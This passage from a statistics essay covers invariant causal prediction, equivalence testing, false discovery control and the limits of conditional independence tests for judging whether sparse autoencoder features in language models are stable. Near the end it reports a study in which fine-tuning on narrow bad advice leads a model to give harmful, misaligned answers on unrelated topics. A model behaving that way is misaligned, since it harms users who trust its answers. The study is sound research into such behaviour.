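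With 50 prompts, no set passes, so the report depends on a convention. Peters and colleagues define the report as empty when the test rejects every set. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* defines it as *all* the candidate variables in that case, because no accepted set excludes any of them. A valid significance test rejects S* at most 5% of the time, so the choice of convention rarely matters. With an equivalence test and a small sample, following the second convention would mean reporting every candidate as a cause.

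Another test tolerates small departures from invariance while keeping the guarantee. *Confirming the Null* (2024) describes a version of TOST with the two hypotheses swapped, so that the null hypothesis is a departure *within* the margin. The analyst rejects a set only if the data show that its departure exceeds the margin. With 50 prompts and a margin of 0.3, the observed shift would have to exceed about 0.63. This test accepts S* at least 95% of the time even if S* is only approximately invariant, so the proof of Theorem 1 still works. It would address Hansen's objection that ICP returns nothing when every set departs slightly from invariance. However, more wrong sets pass, which makes the intersection smaller.

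### Matching the test to the claim

Each claim needs protection against the errors that can make it false.

| Claim | Errors that can make it false | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Every variable in the intersection is a direct cause | rejecting S* | significance test with a valid level |
| At least this many variables in a group are direct causes | rejecting S* | significance test with a valid level |
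| The smallest accepted set is S* | rejecting S*, or accepting a wrong set of the same size or smaller | significance test with a valid level and high power against all those sets |
| Every variable in the union is a direct or indirect cause | rejecting a minimal invariant set, or accepting a wrong set that then counts as minimal | the same, with a stricter threshold for the empty set |
| This set or feature is stable | accepting it when it is not | equivalence test |

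An analyst can make the first and last claims from the same data by using a different test for each. With 100 prompts per distribution, for example, a significance test inside ICP might identify A as a cause of the verb the model chooses, while an equivalence test on {A, B} might be inconclusive. The analyst could then report that A is a cause, but not yet that A and B together predict the verb equally well in news and novels.

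## How the number of candidate features changes the errors

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, and an analyst who tests them all will make some mistakes by chance. If 20 null hypotheses are all true, testing each at the 5% level produces one false rejection on average. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each uses a level of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of *any* false rejection at or below 5%.

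Correcting for the number of tests backfires when the finding is a non-rejection, because a stricter significance level makes invariance harder to reject and more unstable features pass. The case for correcting therefore depends on whether the analyst reports rejections or non-rejections.

### A p-value for each variable

ICP tests sets, but its report is about single variables. Li and Goeman, in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, connect the two by giving each variable its own p-value. The null hypothesis is that variable i is not a direct cause, and the p-value is the largest one among all the sets that omit it:

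p*ᵢ = max p_S, over all sets S that do not contain i

Suppose the wheat study has three candidates, and the invariance tests give these invented p-values:

| Set | p-value |
|---|---|
| the empty set | 0.001 |
| {rainfall} | 0.02 |
| {fertiliser} | 0.004 |
| {price} | 0.03 |
| {rainfall, fertiliser} | 0.60 |
| {rainfall, price} | 0.08 |
| {fertiliser, price} | 0.01 |
| {rainfall, fertiliser, price} | 0.03 |

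Rainfall's p-value is 0.03, the largest p-value among the four sets that omit it. Fertiliser's is 0.08, from {rainfall, price}, and price's is 0.60, from {rainfall, fertiliser}. At the 5% level, only rainfall counts as a cause. Intersecting the accepted sets, {rainfall, fertiliser} and {rainfall, price}, gives the same answer. Li and Goeman prove that the two methods agree whenever at least one set is accepted.

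ICP can compare each p-value with the full 5%. S* omits every variable that is not a cause, so none of these variables can have a smaller p-value than S* does. The chances of a false rejection therefore don't add up across true null hypotheses, unlike in most problems with many tests.

A longer list of candidates still tends to produce more missed causes, though not more false ones, because a single accepted set that omits rainfall keeps it out of the report. Four sets omit rainfall when there are three candidates, 512 when there are ten, and 4,096 when there are 13.

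### Allowing some false causes

ICP limits the chance of reporting even one false cause. Many researchers use a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. This usually gives them more findings because the correction for multiple tests is milder. ICP makes no such correction, so it can't gain findings this way. Its p-values are also not needlessly large, since with perfect invariance tests every cause that the environments can reveal would have a p-value of zero.

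Li and Goeman therefore switch to e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout from a fair one-dollar bet against that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, a payout of 20 or more happens at most 5% of the time, so a large e-value is evidence against it.

For every group G of variables, the method tests the hypothesis that G contains no causes. The p-value is the largest among the sets that share no variable with G, and a conversion formula turns it into an e-value, e_G. The analyst may report a set of variables R if, for every group G,

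e_G ≥ (share of R that belongs to G) / α

One of the groups, G, consists of exactly the non-causes. The share of the report R that belongs to G is therefore the share of false causes, and the condition makes it at most α × e_G. The hypothesis about G is true, so the expected value of e_G is at most 1, and the expected share of false causes is at most α. This guarantee holds even if several reports meet the condition and the analyst looks at all of them before choosing one.

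The choice of conversion formula affects how much the method finds. The simplest formula gives an e-value of 1/α if the p-value is at most α and zero otherwise, which reproduces ICP exactly. A more gradual formula gives positive e-values to some p-values above α, but it must then require a smaller p-value for the maximum e-value. At the 5% level, one such formula requires a p-value below about 0.009 to reach the maximum of 20. Li and Goeman design variants that leave less of the allowable e-value unused.

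### Ten candidates, eight causes

Li and Goeman illustrate their methods on simulated data with ten candidates, all of which are true causes except variables 2 and 6. In one data set, the p-values were as follows.

| p-value | Variables with this p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.049 | 4 |
| 0.223 | 9 |
| 0.234 | 8 |
| 0.246 | 2 and 6 |
| 0.263 | 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 |

At the unusually lenient level of 20%, ICP reports only variable 4. Five variables share the p-value 0.263, probably because one accepted set, {2, 4, 6, 8, 9}, omits all five.

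The false discovery method permits 43 different reports. One is {2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10}, which contains five true causes and two false ones. Its false share is 29%, which is above 20%, but the guarantee only limits the average false share over many data sets.

The lower bound on the number of causes in a chosen group, which is the smallest overlap between the group and any accepted set, gives a more precise result. For the group {1, 4, 6, 9}, the bound is three, which is also the true number. Variables 1, 6 and 9 all have p-values above 20%, and each is missing from some accepted set. But every accepted set, including S* if it passes, contains at least three of the four variables, which the separate p-values don't show.

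In a second data set, analysed at the 10% level, ICP reported variables 3, 4 and 5. The false discovery method let the analyst add 1 and 10, which are also causes. The lower bound on the number of causes among the ten candidates was six.

The false discovery rate stayed below its limit in all 12 simulated settings, each with 200 data sets. The method found more true causes than ICP in many settings, but it found fewer when the interventions were weak and the level was strict, even though its error standard is looser than ICP's.

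In the data on American pupils, the false discovery method added only one variable to the two causes that ICP had found, an indicator for pupils who were neither African American nor Hispanic. Li and Goeman doubt that this is a direct cause and suspect that it stands in for things like school quality and family resources. The lower bound is again more useful. With 90% probability, at least three of these four variables are causes: the test score, the father's lack of a degree, low family income and the ethnicity indicator.

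As long as the test of S* is valid, low power doesn't undermine any of these guarantees, just as it doesn't undermine ICP's.

### When many decisions must be right at once

The smallest-set rule has no such protection. Patel measured this in a simulation with eight candidates and three causes. The rule returns S* only if the test accepts S* and rejects all 36 sets of one or two variables.

| Sample size | S* accepted | Incomplete subsets of S* rejected | Single consequences of the target rejected | S* accepted and every smaller set rejected |
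|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 92% | 94% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Each kind of decision was right at least 92% of the time, yet at 500 samples the rule's full requirement held in only 38% of runs (three of eight). Eight runs is a small number, but the gap is about what one would expect. If 37 independent decisions are each right 97% of the time, all of them are right only about a third of the time. Patel notes that the chance of at least one error can be as large as the number of sets times the error rate for each.

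A Bonferroni correction would lead to more errors here, because it makes each test less likely to reject, and 36 of the 37 tests should reject. The rule needs more power, which the larger samples provided.

### Screening 10,000 features

An analyst who wants a list of stable features has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the analyst tests 10,000 candidate features separately, each on 50 news and 50 novel prompts. Of these features, 1,000 are perfectly invariant, and the other 9,000 shift by 0.3 standard deviations, as in the running example.

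The t-test at the 5% level passes 95% of the stable features and 68% of the unstable ones, which is 950 stable and about 6,100 unstable features. About 87% of the roughly 7,000 features that pass are therefore unstable, only slightly less than the 90% before the test.

With a Bonferroni correction, the level for each feature is 0.05/10,000, or five in a million. The observed shift must now exceed 4.56 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the power falls from 32% to about 0.1%. The test rejects about ten of the 9,000 unstable features and passes nearly everything else. As designed, the correction makes it unlikely that the analyst wrongly calls any stable feature unstable, but the analyst wants to avoid accepting unstable features as stable.

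An equivalence test reverses this, because a feature passes only when the test rejects its null hypothesis. A stricter level makes passing harder, so the correction reduces the number of features wrongly accepted as invariant. The table gives the average counts for each option, with a margin of 0.3 for the equivalence tests.

| Test | Prompts per distribution | Stable features passed, of 1,000 | Unstable features passed, of 9,000 | Unstable share of passes |
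|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test, 5% level | 50 | 950 | 6,100 | 87% |
| t-test, Bonferroni | 50 | 1,000 | 8,990 | 90% |
| t-test, 5% level | 290 | 950 | 440 | 32% |
| Equivalence test, 5% level | 190 | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| Equivalence test, false discovery rate of 5% | 340 | 800 | 38 | 5% |
| Equivalence test, Bonferroni | 720 | 800 | 0.05 | below 0.01% |

With 290 prompts per distribution, the t-test has the 95% power that Neyman wanted, but about a third of the features it passes are still unstable. An uncorrected equivalence test does no better. Both tests pass about 5% of the unstable features, and because unstable features are nine times as common as stable ones, that 5% makes up a large share of the passes. The share of passes that are wrong depends both on the error rates of a single test and on how common stable features are, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

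The Bonferroni correction solves this by requiring a feature's observed shift to be at least 4.42 standard errors inside the margin. The chance that even one unstable feature gets onto the list is then below 5%, but keeping 80% power for stable features takes about 720 prompts per distribution instead of 190.

Controlling the false discovery rate takes fewer prompts. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the 10,000 p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × 0.05/10,000, and passes the k features with the smallest p-values. In this example, 80% power takes about 340 prompts per distribution, and about 38 of the 838 features that pass are unstable. *An equivalence test between features lists*, which compares lists of genes, similarly recommends a Bonferroni-type correction for up to some tens of equivalence tests and suggests controlling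 the false discovery rate for very large numbers of tests.

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the extra data. With 720 prompts per distribution, an uncorrected t-test would also pass only about one unstable feature. With 50 prompts, which is too few, the equivalence test passes no features, while the t-test passes thousands of unstable ones without any warning.

The correction is needed because many features can be unstable at the same time, so testing 10,000 features can produce up to 10,000 false passes. In a single TOST, by contrast, only one of the two one-sided tests can wrongly reject its null hypothesis, as *Multiple testing* (2026) points out.

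A claim that *all* of ten features, chosen in advance, are stable needs no correction, for the same reason that a set which must pass separate tests of its mean, slope and variance needs none. Many drug regulators use this rule when they require a generic drug to match the original in both total exposure and peak concentration, according to *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues, 2025). This rule again reduces power. If ten stable features each have an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time.

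### Picking the features that look most stable

The analyst might keep only the 100 features with the smallest observed shifts, instead of every feature that passes. With 50 prompts per distribution, these features all have observed shifts below about 0.007 standard deviations and p-values above 0.97. Yet about 75 of them have a true shift of 0.3 standard deviations.

With so many unstable features, chance alone gives hundreds of them an observed shift close to zero. Selecting features that passed the t-test already made the average observed shift about a third too small, and selecting the smallest shifts out of 10,000 hides the instability completely.

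Testing the 100 features again on the same prompts can't reveal the problem. All 100 will pass, because the analyst chose them for doing well on those prompts. Choosing features on one set of prompts and testing them on another fixes this, because the chance errors that made a feature look stable are unlikely to recur on new data.

The second test must also reliably exclude unstable features. A t-test on 50 fresh prompts per distribution would pass about 50 of the 75 unstable features. An equivalence test with a Bonferroni correction for 100 features needs about 465 fresh prompts per distribution for 80% power. With that many prompts, it would pass about 20 stable features, with at most a 5% chance of passing any unstable ones.

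Splitting the work into two stages takes 515 prompts per distribution in total, compared with 720 for testing all 10,000 features at once, but it finds 20 stable features instead of 800. It saves less here than in fields where each extra variable costs money to measure, because one run of the model on a prompt yields the activations of every feature. The two-stage approach makes sense if the analyst needs only a few stable features or has already used some prompts to explore.

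Some recent work on sparse autoencoders separates the data in this way. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its data to train the autoencoder, 20% to decide which concept a feature represents, and 20% to test whether removing the feature affects that concept.

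Analysts can also select results by choosing when to stop collecting data. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, warns that researchers may monitor an evaluation while it runs or steer it towards suspected failures, which makes it hard to tell a stable causal claim from an effect of sampling. Stopping early is especially tempting when a claim of invariance is based on a t-test, because almost every feature passes when the sample is small. Checking an equivalence test repeatedly also raises its false acceptance rate above 5%, unless the test corrects for the repeated checks.

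### What false discovery control covers for autoencoder features

Several recent papers correct for multiple testing when they test sparse autoencoder features. In all of them, the finding is a rejection of the null hypothesis, so the correction makes false findings less likely, as usual. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, looks for features of the language model GPT-2 small related to its failures on a grammatical task. It applies a Bonferroni-type correction across 24,576 tests because a person then interprets each significant feature by hand.

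Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to find features related to the sentiment of film reviews. For each feature, the method creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the sentiment label. A feature counts as a discovery if it predicts the label better than its copy by a wide enough margin. The method selected 129 of the 512 most active features in a small model, at a false discovery rate of 10%.

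The guarantee assumes that the copies imitate the real features well. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which is a doubtful fit for features that are often exactly zero. For example, one of the ten top-ranked features was active on only 5% of the reviews.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of features the method did not select carry no relevant signal. Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't support that conclusion, because it only limits false findings among the 129 selected features. The other 383 may include relevant ones that the method lacked the power to detect. Dismissing them is the same mistake as accepting invariance because a weak test found no change.

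Even a correctly selected feature may have little effect on the model's output, so controlling selection errors does little to predict what an intervention will do. Guo and colleagues selected features with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and then studied the effects of intervening on features. A regression of the output on a feature's activation correctly predicted the direction of the effect of removing that feature in only 17 to 35% of cases, depending on the model, counting a prediction of no effect as wrong. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the activations, were right in 91 to 97% of cases.

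*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* comes to a similar conclusion. It takes features that are much more active than usual before a particular word and tests whether removing them harms the prediction of that word more than other predictions. Removal had this specific effect for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of equally active control features. Activity is clearly informative, but most of the features had no demonstrated specific effect. Some of these may have effects too small for the test to detect.

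In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera controls the false discovery rate for claims that a feature causally affects the model's output. The method compares the output with and without the feature and accumulates the evidence in an e-value. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values then selects the features. The error guarantee holds under any dependence between features and whenever the researcher stops. Of 89 candidates in GPT-2 small, the method selected six at the 5% level, each with an e-value of at least 297. Knockoffs selected none on the same data. The result is good evidence that those six features matter for the task, but not that the other 83 don't.

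None of these error rates limits how many features an analyst wrongly calls stable. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) comes closest to doing so. It tests whether about 10,000 autoencoder concepts appear more often in one group of texts than in another, such as answers from treated and untreated participants in an experiment. The method limits the chance of making k or more false rejections, where the researcher chooses k. The same calculation gives a confidence interval for every concept. If the researcher sets the level at 5%, there is at most a 5% chance that k or more of these intervals miss the true difference.

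Those intervals can also support claims of stability. If an analyst fixes a margin in advance and accepts every concept whose interval lies inside it, an acceptance can be wrong only if the interval doesn't contain the true difference. With at least 95% probability, fewer than k of the acceptances are false, however many concepts the analyst tested. In Carlson's application, accepting a concept would show that it is about equally common in both groups. To show that a feature is invariant in ICP's sense, the analyst would need such intervals for the relationship between the feature and the model's output.

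## Whether a valid and powerful invariance test can exist

The calculations so far have mostly compared mean residuals from a correct linear model, where a t-test keeps its level and its power is easy to work out. Fine and Hudgens warned that a test covering the target's whole conditional distribution might have far lower power. Without further assumptions, no valid test of this kind has more power than rolling a twenty-sided die, which rejects 5% of the time whatever the data.

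### Hiding the target in the far decimals

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) studies tests of whether X is independent of Y given a continuous Z. In an invariance test, X is the target, Y is the environment label and Z holds the values of the candidate set. The paper proves that if a test rejects with probability at most α under every conditionally independent distribution, it also rejects with probability at most α under every other distribution. This is true at any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

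Ordinary independence is much easier to test than conditional independence. An analyst can check whether the target's distribution differs between news and novels, ignoring the features, by shuffling the environment labels many times and seeing whether the real difference is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones. This permutation test is valid for any distribution. Conditioning on a feature would require shuffling labels only among prompts with the same activation, which is impossible with a continuous feature because no two prompts share an activation.

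The proof hides the target inside the feature. Suppose a test detects some unstable feature more than 5% of the time. We can keep the first eight decimals of each activation and write the digits of the target after them. A prompt with an activation of 0.41732856 and a logit difference of 1.37 then gets the activation 0.41732856137. The exact altered activation determines the target, so the environment label adds no further information about it and the altered feature is invariant. But the activations have barely changed, so the test still rejects more than 5% of the time, which violates its 5% level. If a test is sensitive to the ninth decimal, the target's digits can start further along. The full proof also adds a little noise to keep the variables continuous, and handles tests whose rejection rule is so irregular that tiny changes matter.

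### A discrete environment label

The problem is no easier when the environment label takes only a few values, as Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) show in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*. Their simpler proof divides the range of each variable into small bins. It then cuts each bin of Z into sub-bins, one for each pair of X and Y bins, and moves Z into the sub-bin that matches the bins X and Y fall in. The result also holds when X and Y are discrete, so the difficulty comes from Z being continuous.

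These proofs treat each observation's environment as random, but an analyst who collects 50 prompts from each corpus fixes the sample sizes in advance. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves the same impossibility result for fixed sample sizes.

A discrete *conditioning* variable does help. If a feature is only ever on or off, the analyst can run a permutation test within each group and combine the results. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), testing may also be possible when the conditioning variable is partly discrete. Many sparse autoencoder latents are partly discrete because they are exactly zero on most prompts. An analyst can validly compare news and novels among the prompts where the latent is zero, but this leaves the relationship untested where the latent is active. Computers also store activations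 with finite precision, which makes them all discrete in principle, but this helps little if most values occur only once in the sample.

### How much the theorem matters in practice

The t-test is widely used despite a similar impossibility result. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) recalls that Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no test of whether a mean is zero can keep its level for all distributions with finite variance and still have power. The t-test has a weaker guarantee. For each of these distributions, its error rate approaches 5% as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them.

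Two earlier papers claimed that conditional independence tests could offer the same guarantee and still detect every violation given enough data. Both proofs were flawed, and Sutherland shows that no such test exists. For any test with this guarantee, there are violations it detects with a probability arbitrarily close to 5%, however large the sample. Given enough data, some tests detect every violation above a threshold chosen in advance. This helps an analyst who only cares about violations above some margin, but it doesn't establish the error rate with 2,000 prompts.

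Hidden digits are also unlikely to be the reason a test gives a wrong result in practice. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, studied a popular kernel-based test and found that errors in estimating the conditional mean are a key cause of its false rejections, because flaws in the fitted curve can look like real dependence. The test's power depends on the kernel used to measure similarity between values of the conditioning variables, but kernel choices that raise power also tend to raise false rejections.

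### Why an equivalence test can't confirm a whole curve

Asking only for near-invariance does not avoid the problem if the relationship has to be nearly the same *everywhere*. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, examine the use of a randomised experiment to check an observational study, which unmeasured confounders may have biased. The treatment effect can differ between people, so the observational study estimates a curve, with one effect for each combination of characteristics x. The correction function is

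Δ(x) = true effect at x − observational estimate at x

The analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit and tests the claim that Δ(x) lies between them at almost every x. A falsification test takes this claim as its null hypothesis, while an equivalence test takes the opposite. Fawkes and colleagues prove that every valid equivalence test of this kind has power no greater than its level. At the 5% level, such a test confirms even a perfectly unbiased study at most 5% of the time.

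Suppose Δ(x) is zero everywhere in one study. A second study is identical, except that one participant in a billion belongs to a group for which the estimate is badly wrong. The invariance claim is false in the second study, but an experiment with 1,000 participants has only about a one-in-a-million chance of including anyone from that group. A test that often confirms the claim in the first study will therefore confirm it almost as often in the second.

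Falsification is possible because it can use averages. If Δ(x) stays within the limits everywhere, its average over any large group does too, so an average clearly outside them refutes the claim. Fawkes and colleagues prove that falsification tests can detect some violations, but not all. The hidden-digits construction fails here because the observational estimate is a fixed curve. Hiding the outcome in x would move the true effect away from that curve, so the claim would be false.

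The theorem doesn't apply to the equivalence tests in the news-and-novels example because they compare averages. If one prompt in a billion has a residual that is off by 20 logits, the mean moves by only 0.00000002 logits. The tests need some limit on how large residuals can be, since otherwise a rare but extreme enough prompt could move the mean by any amount. The slope of a fitted line is similarly hard for a few prompts to move. If the relationship is linear in both environments, the slopes and intercepts determine the difference between the two lines everywhere, so that difference can't have a narrow spike.

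An analyst can therefore show that the mean residuals for news and novels differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Showing that the relationship differs by less than 0.3 at *every* activation requires an assumption that rules out spikes. Fawkes and colleagues assume that Δ(x) is a random draw from a family of smooth curves, and derive intervals that hold at every x simultaneously. Simpler 95% intervals from the same model contained the true effect only about 79% of the time, even in simulations built to satisfy the smoothness assumption.

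### Patel's calibration study

Patel's chosen test was one of five designs compared on the same simulated data, with 2,000 samples, five environments and a nominal level of 5%. The target depended on its causes linearly, through a curve that kept rising overall, or through a curve that levelled off. The table gives the share of runs in which each design rejected S* or a wrong set.

| Test design | S*, linear | S*, rising curve | S*, levelling off | Set lacking a cause | S* plus a consequence of the target |
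|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with similar predicted targets | 49% | 50% | 24% | 98% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Flexible model, no groups | 6% | 2% | 16% | 100% | 86% |
| Flexible model, groups with similar covariates (chosen) | 7% | 6% | 9% | 100% | 28% |
| The same, with a linear adjustment in each group | 4% | 6% | 8% | 100% | 16% |

The first design compares residuals among observations with similar predicted targets. But different combinations of covariates can lead to the same prediction, so the environments still differ within a group, and so do the model's errors.

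Shah and Peters proposed the generalised covariance measure as a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. It uses the candidate set to predict the target and, separately, the environment, then checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. The test is valid in large samples, under mild further conditions, if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n. It has power only against departures from invariance that leave the residuals correlated on average. It would miss the earlier example where the slope is 2 in one environment and −1 in the other, because the differences at positive and negative predictor values cancel.

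Much of this test's failure came from a poorly tuned regression. Weakening the regularisation, a setting that keeps the fitted curve simple, reduced the false rejections from 100% to 13%, although that is still well above 5%. Patel attributes the failure to the strong interventions, which make the environment almost predictable from the covariates, but they can't be the whole explanation.

The chosen design fits a flexible model, groups observations with similar covariates, and shuffles the environment labels within each group. With 150 runs per setting, a 5% error rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so only the 9% rate is hard to attribute to chance. The design has low power, however, to reject sets that contain a consequence of the target. Without grouping, the test rejects 86% of these sets, but it also wrongly rejects S* in 16% of runs when the curve levels off.

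Patel preferred the better-calibrated test because an analyst with real data can't check calibration without knowing the shape of the relationship. Low power also does little harm to the smallest-set rule, which reaches S* before any larger set that contains it. Neither reason helps someone who wants to endorse one particular set as stable.

### Informative environments are harder to compare

Without differences between environments, the data can't distinguish S* from other sets, but large differences make the test less reliable. Suppose a feature's activations are normally distributed in both corpora and the averages are four standard deviations apart. An analyst could identify the corpus from the activation alone 98% of the time. Hardly any news and novel prompts have similar activations, so the test must rely on a fitted curve to compare them. If the curve is too high in one region and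 too low in another, the residuals differ between corpora even though the relationship is the same.

The linear adjustment in the last row of Patel's table was meant to remove such errors, but it also removed part of the real signal, because a change in the relationship can look like a local trend. Patel writes that no statistic can make up for a lack of overlap in the design.

The earlier example in which play scripts replaced novels avoided this problem because the corpora differed in dialogue, which the tested set left out, and not in the tested feature. That is ideal for testing one set, but ICP tests every set, so the variable left out of one set is included in another. A large shift in dialogue makes {A} easy to reject but {A, B} harder to test.

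### Targets with several causes

Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared 15 versions of six nonlinear tests inside ICP, using simulated data from a fixed graph of six variables. The methods reported false causes in about 5% of runs or fewer. For most methods, overlap with the true set, measured as in Patel's recovery experiment, averaged around 0.4. This average is misleading because two of the six targets had no causes, so reporting no causes was correct for them. A baseline that ignored the data and reported no causes 95% of the time scored almost as well on average.

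The overlap reached at most about a third for a target with one cause, and at most about a tenth for the only target with three. Heinze-Deml and colleagues conclude that high power is hard to achieve with more than two direct causes. A target with more causes has more incomplete sets that the test must reject. But the evidence for a cut-off at two is weak because it comes from one target in one graph. Some simulated experiments also left one of that target's three causes undisturbed, and no test could have identified that cause from those data.

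Raising the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 lowered the overlap for the target with one cause, so more data did not always help. The fitted curves were slightly wrong, and with more data the tests detected those errors and rejected S* more often. This problem may not show up in the share of reports with false causes, because ICP may still report nothing, or only true causes, after rejecting S*.

### Assumptions that buy power

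Linearity buys the most, because the test then has to compare only a few numbers. Halving the minimum detectable departure takes four times as much data, however many variables the set contains. But a wrong linear model can do worse than miss causes. In an example by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, X₁ causes the target Y, and X₂ is a consequence of both:

Y = X₁ + 0.5X₁² + noise

X₂ = 0.5X₁² − X₁ + Y + noise

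If the two noise terms are normal with equal variance, the squared terms cancel and the best prediction of Y from both variables is the linear function X₁ + 0.5X₂. The best prediction from X₁ alone is curved. With enough data, a linear test therefore rejects the true set {X₁} and accepts only {X₁, X₂}, so ICP reports X₂, an effect of Y, as a cause. The example depends on finely tuned coefficients, but it shows that the linear test can lose its guarantee.

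An analyst can check linearity by plotting the residuals against each feature within each environment and seeing whether squared terms improve predictions on new prompts. A non-significant squared term is weak evidence of linearity for the same reason that a non-significant shift is weak evidence of invariance, so the confidence interval for the curvature matters more. Heinze-Deml and colleagues advise using the linear test when there are strong reasons to expect linearity. Otherwise, an analyst can run the linear test first, move to a nonlinear test if the linear one rejects every set, and correct for running two procedures.

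Smoothness is a weaker assumption. It allows the relationship to be curved but not to change abruptly between nearby activations, which rules out hidden digits and narrow spikes. The analyst can then group prompts with similar activations and compare environments within each group. Neykov and colleagues prove that, with one conditioning variable and discrete X and Y, the smallest reliably detectable departure shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as much data. This result would cover a test of which verb the model picks, given one feature. They compare the rate with a standard formula for a related problem, n^(−2/(4+d)) for d variables. If that formula carries over to larger candidate sets, halving the detectable departure takes about 11 times as much data with three features and 128 times as much with ten.

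Data alone can't establish smoothness, because they contain no information about variation finer than the gaps between observations. Assuming smoothness has to be justified by knowledge of the process. For example, researchers don't expect the tenth decimal of an activation to encode the next verb. An analyst can still repeat the test with narrower groups. If the result changes a lot, that suggests the relationship varies within the original groups.

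Overlap is the easiest assumption to check. The analyst trains a classifier to predict the environment from the candidate features and measures its accuracy on new prompts. Accuracy close to 100% means the environments share too little of the feature space for a reliable comparison. Restricting the test to the shared region helps, but the conclusion then applies only there. Sutherland notes that valid tests with power exist even without smoothness if the analyst knows the exact probability of each environment given the features. Analysts rarely know these probabilities.

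An analyst can also check the whole procedure by simulation. The analyst keeps the real features and environment labels, replaces the target with artificial values generated from one curve for all environments, and runs the test many times. It should reject about 5% of the time. If the analyst then adds a known departure to the artificial target, the rejection rate gives the power to detect that departure. Repeating this with several plausible curves is important because the ungrouped test in Patel's study looked well calibrated until the curve levelled off.

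## How much a sample of model activations can show

The worked examples so far count each prompt as one observation. But a language model produces activations at every token, so an analyst can record thousands of measurements from a few dozen prompts. These measurements contain less information than the same number of independent ones would, because activations from the same prompt tend to be similar.

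### Tokens from the same prompt

Suppose the analyst who compares news with novels records a residual at each of 20 tokens in 50 prompts from each corpus, which gives 1,000 residuals per corpus. If a prompt has an unusual topic, all 20 of its residuals may be too high by chance, and averaging them would not remove the error they share.

Let k be the number of prompts, m the number of tokens per prompt, and ρ the correlation between two residuals from the same prompt. The variance of the mean residual is

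σ²/(km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first part is the variance for km independent residuals. The factor in brackets is there because each residual shares some of its error with the m − 1 others in its prompt. Dividing the number of residuals by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent residuals that would estimate the mean equally well:

effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

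If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 10.5, and the 1,000 residuals carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. Recording more tokens per prompt hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 100 here. Doubling the number of prompts raises it to 190. Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to 513.

An analyst who treats the tokens as independent calculates a standard error of 0.045 standard deviations for the difference between the corpora, but the true standard error is 0.145. The table shows how this underestimate affects a t-test at the 5% level and an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3.

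| Unit of analysis | t-test rejects a stable feature | t-test rejects a shift of 0.3 | Equivalence test passes a stable feature | Equivalence test passes a shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens per corpus | 55% | 93% | 88% | 31% |
| 50 prompts per corpus | 5% | 54% | 33% | 4% |

When each token counts as a separate observation, the t-test rejects a perfectly stable feature more than half the time. If ICP used this test, it would reject S* just as often, and the guarantee of Theorem 1 would fall from 95% to 45%. The equivalence test certifies an unstable feature as stable 31% of the time, although its nominal error limit is 5%.

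The analyst can avoid both errors by averaging the residuals within each prompt and comparing 50 averages with 50 averages, which requires no estimate of ρ. Prompts can be correlated too, for example when several come from the same novel or template. The novel or template is then the right unit to average over.

### Questions and training runs

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, asks why a language model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf samples up to 50 answers to each question but treats the question as the unit of analysis. After fine-tuning, 27.7% of 2,100 answers were misaligned, with a 95% confidence interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the answers were independent, the interval would be about 25.8% to 29.6%. The published interval is about as wide as 175 independent answers would give.

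This matters for the study's null results. Removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers to zero, but removing them from the weight updates left it about the same (26.6% against 26.7%). Nadaf calls the second intervention inert. If these rates are as uncertain as the 27.7%, the data rule out an effect anywhere near as large as that of the activation change, but may not rule out one of a few percentage points.

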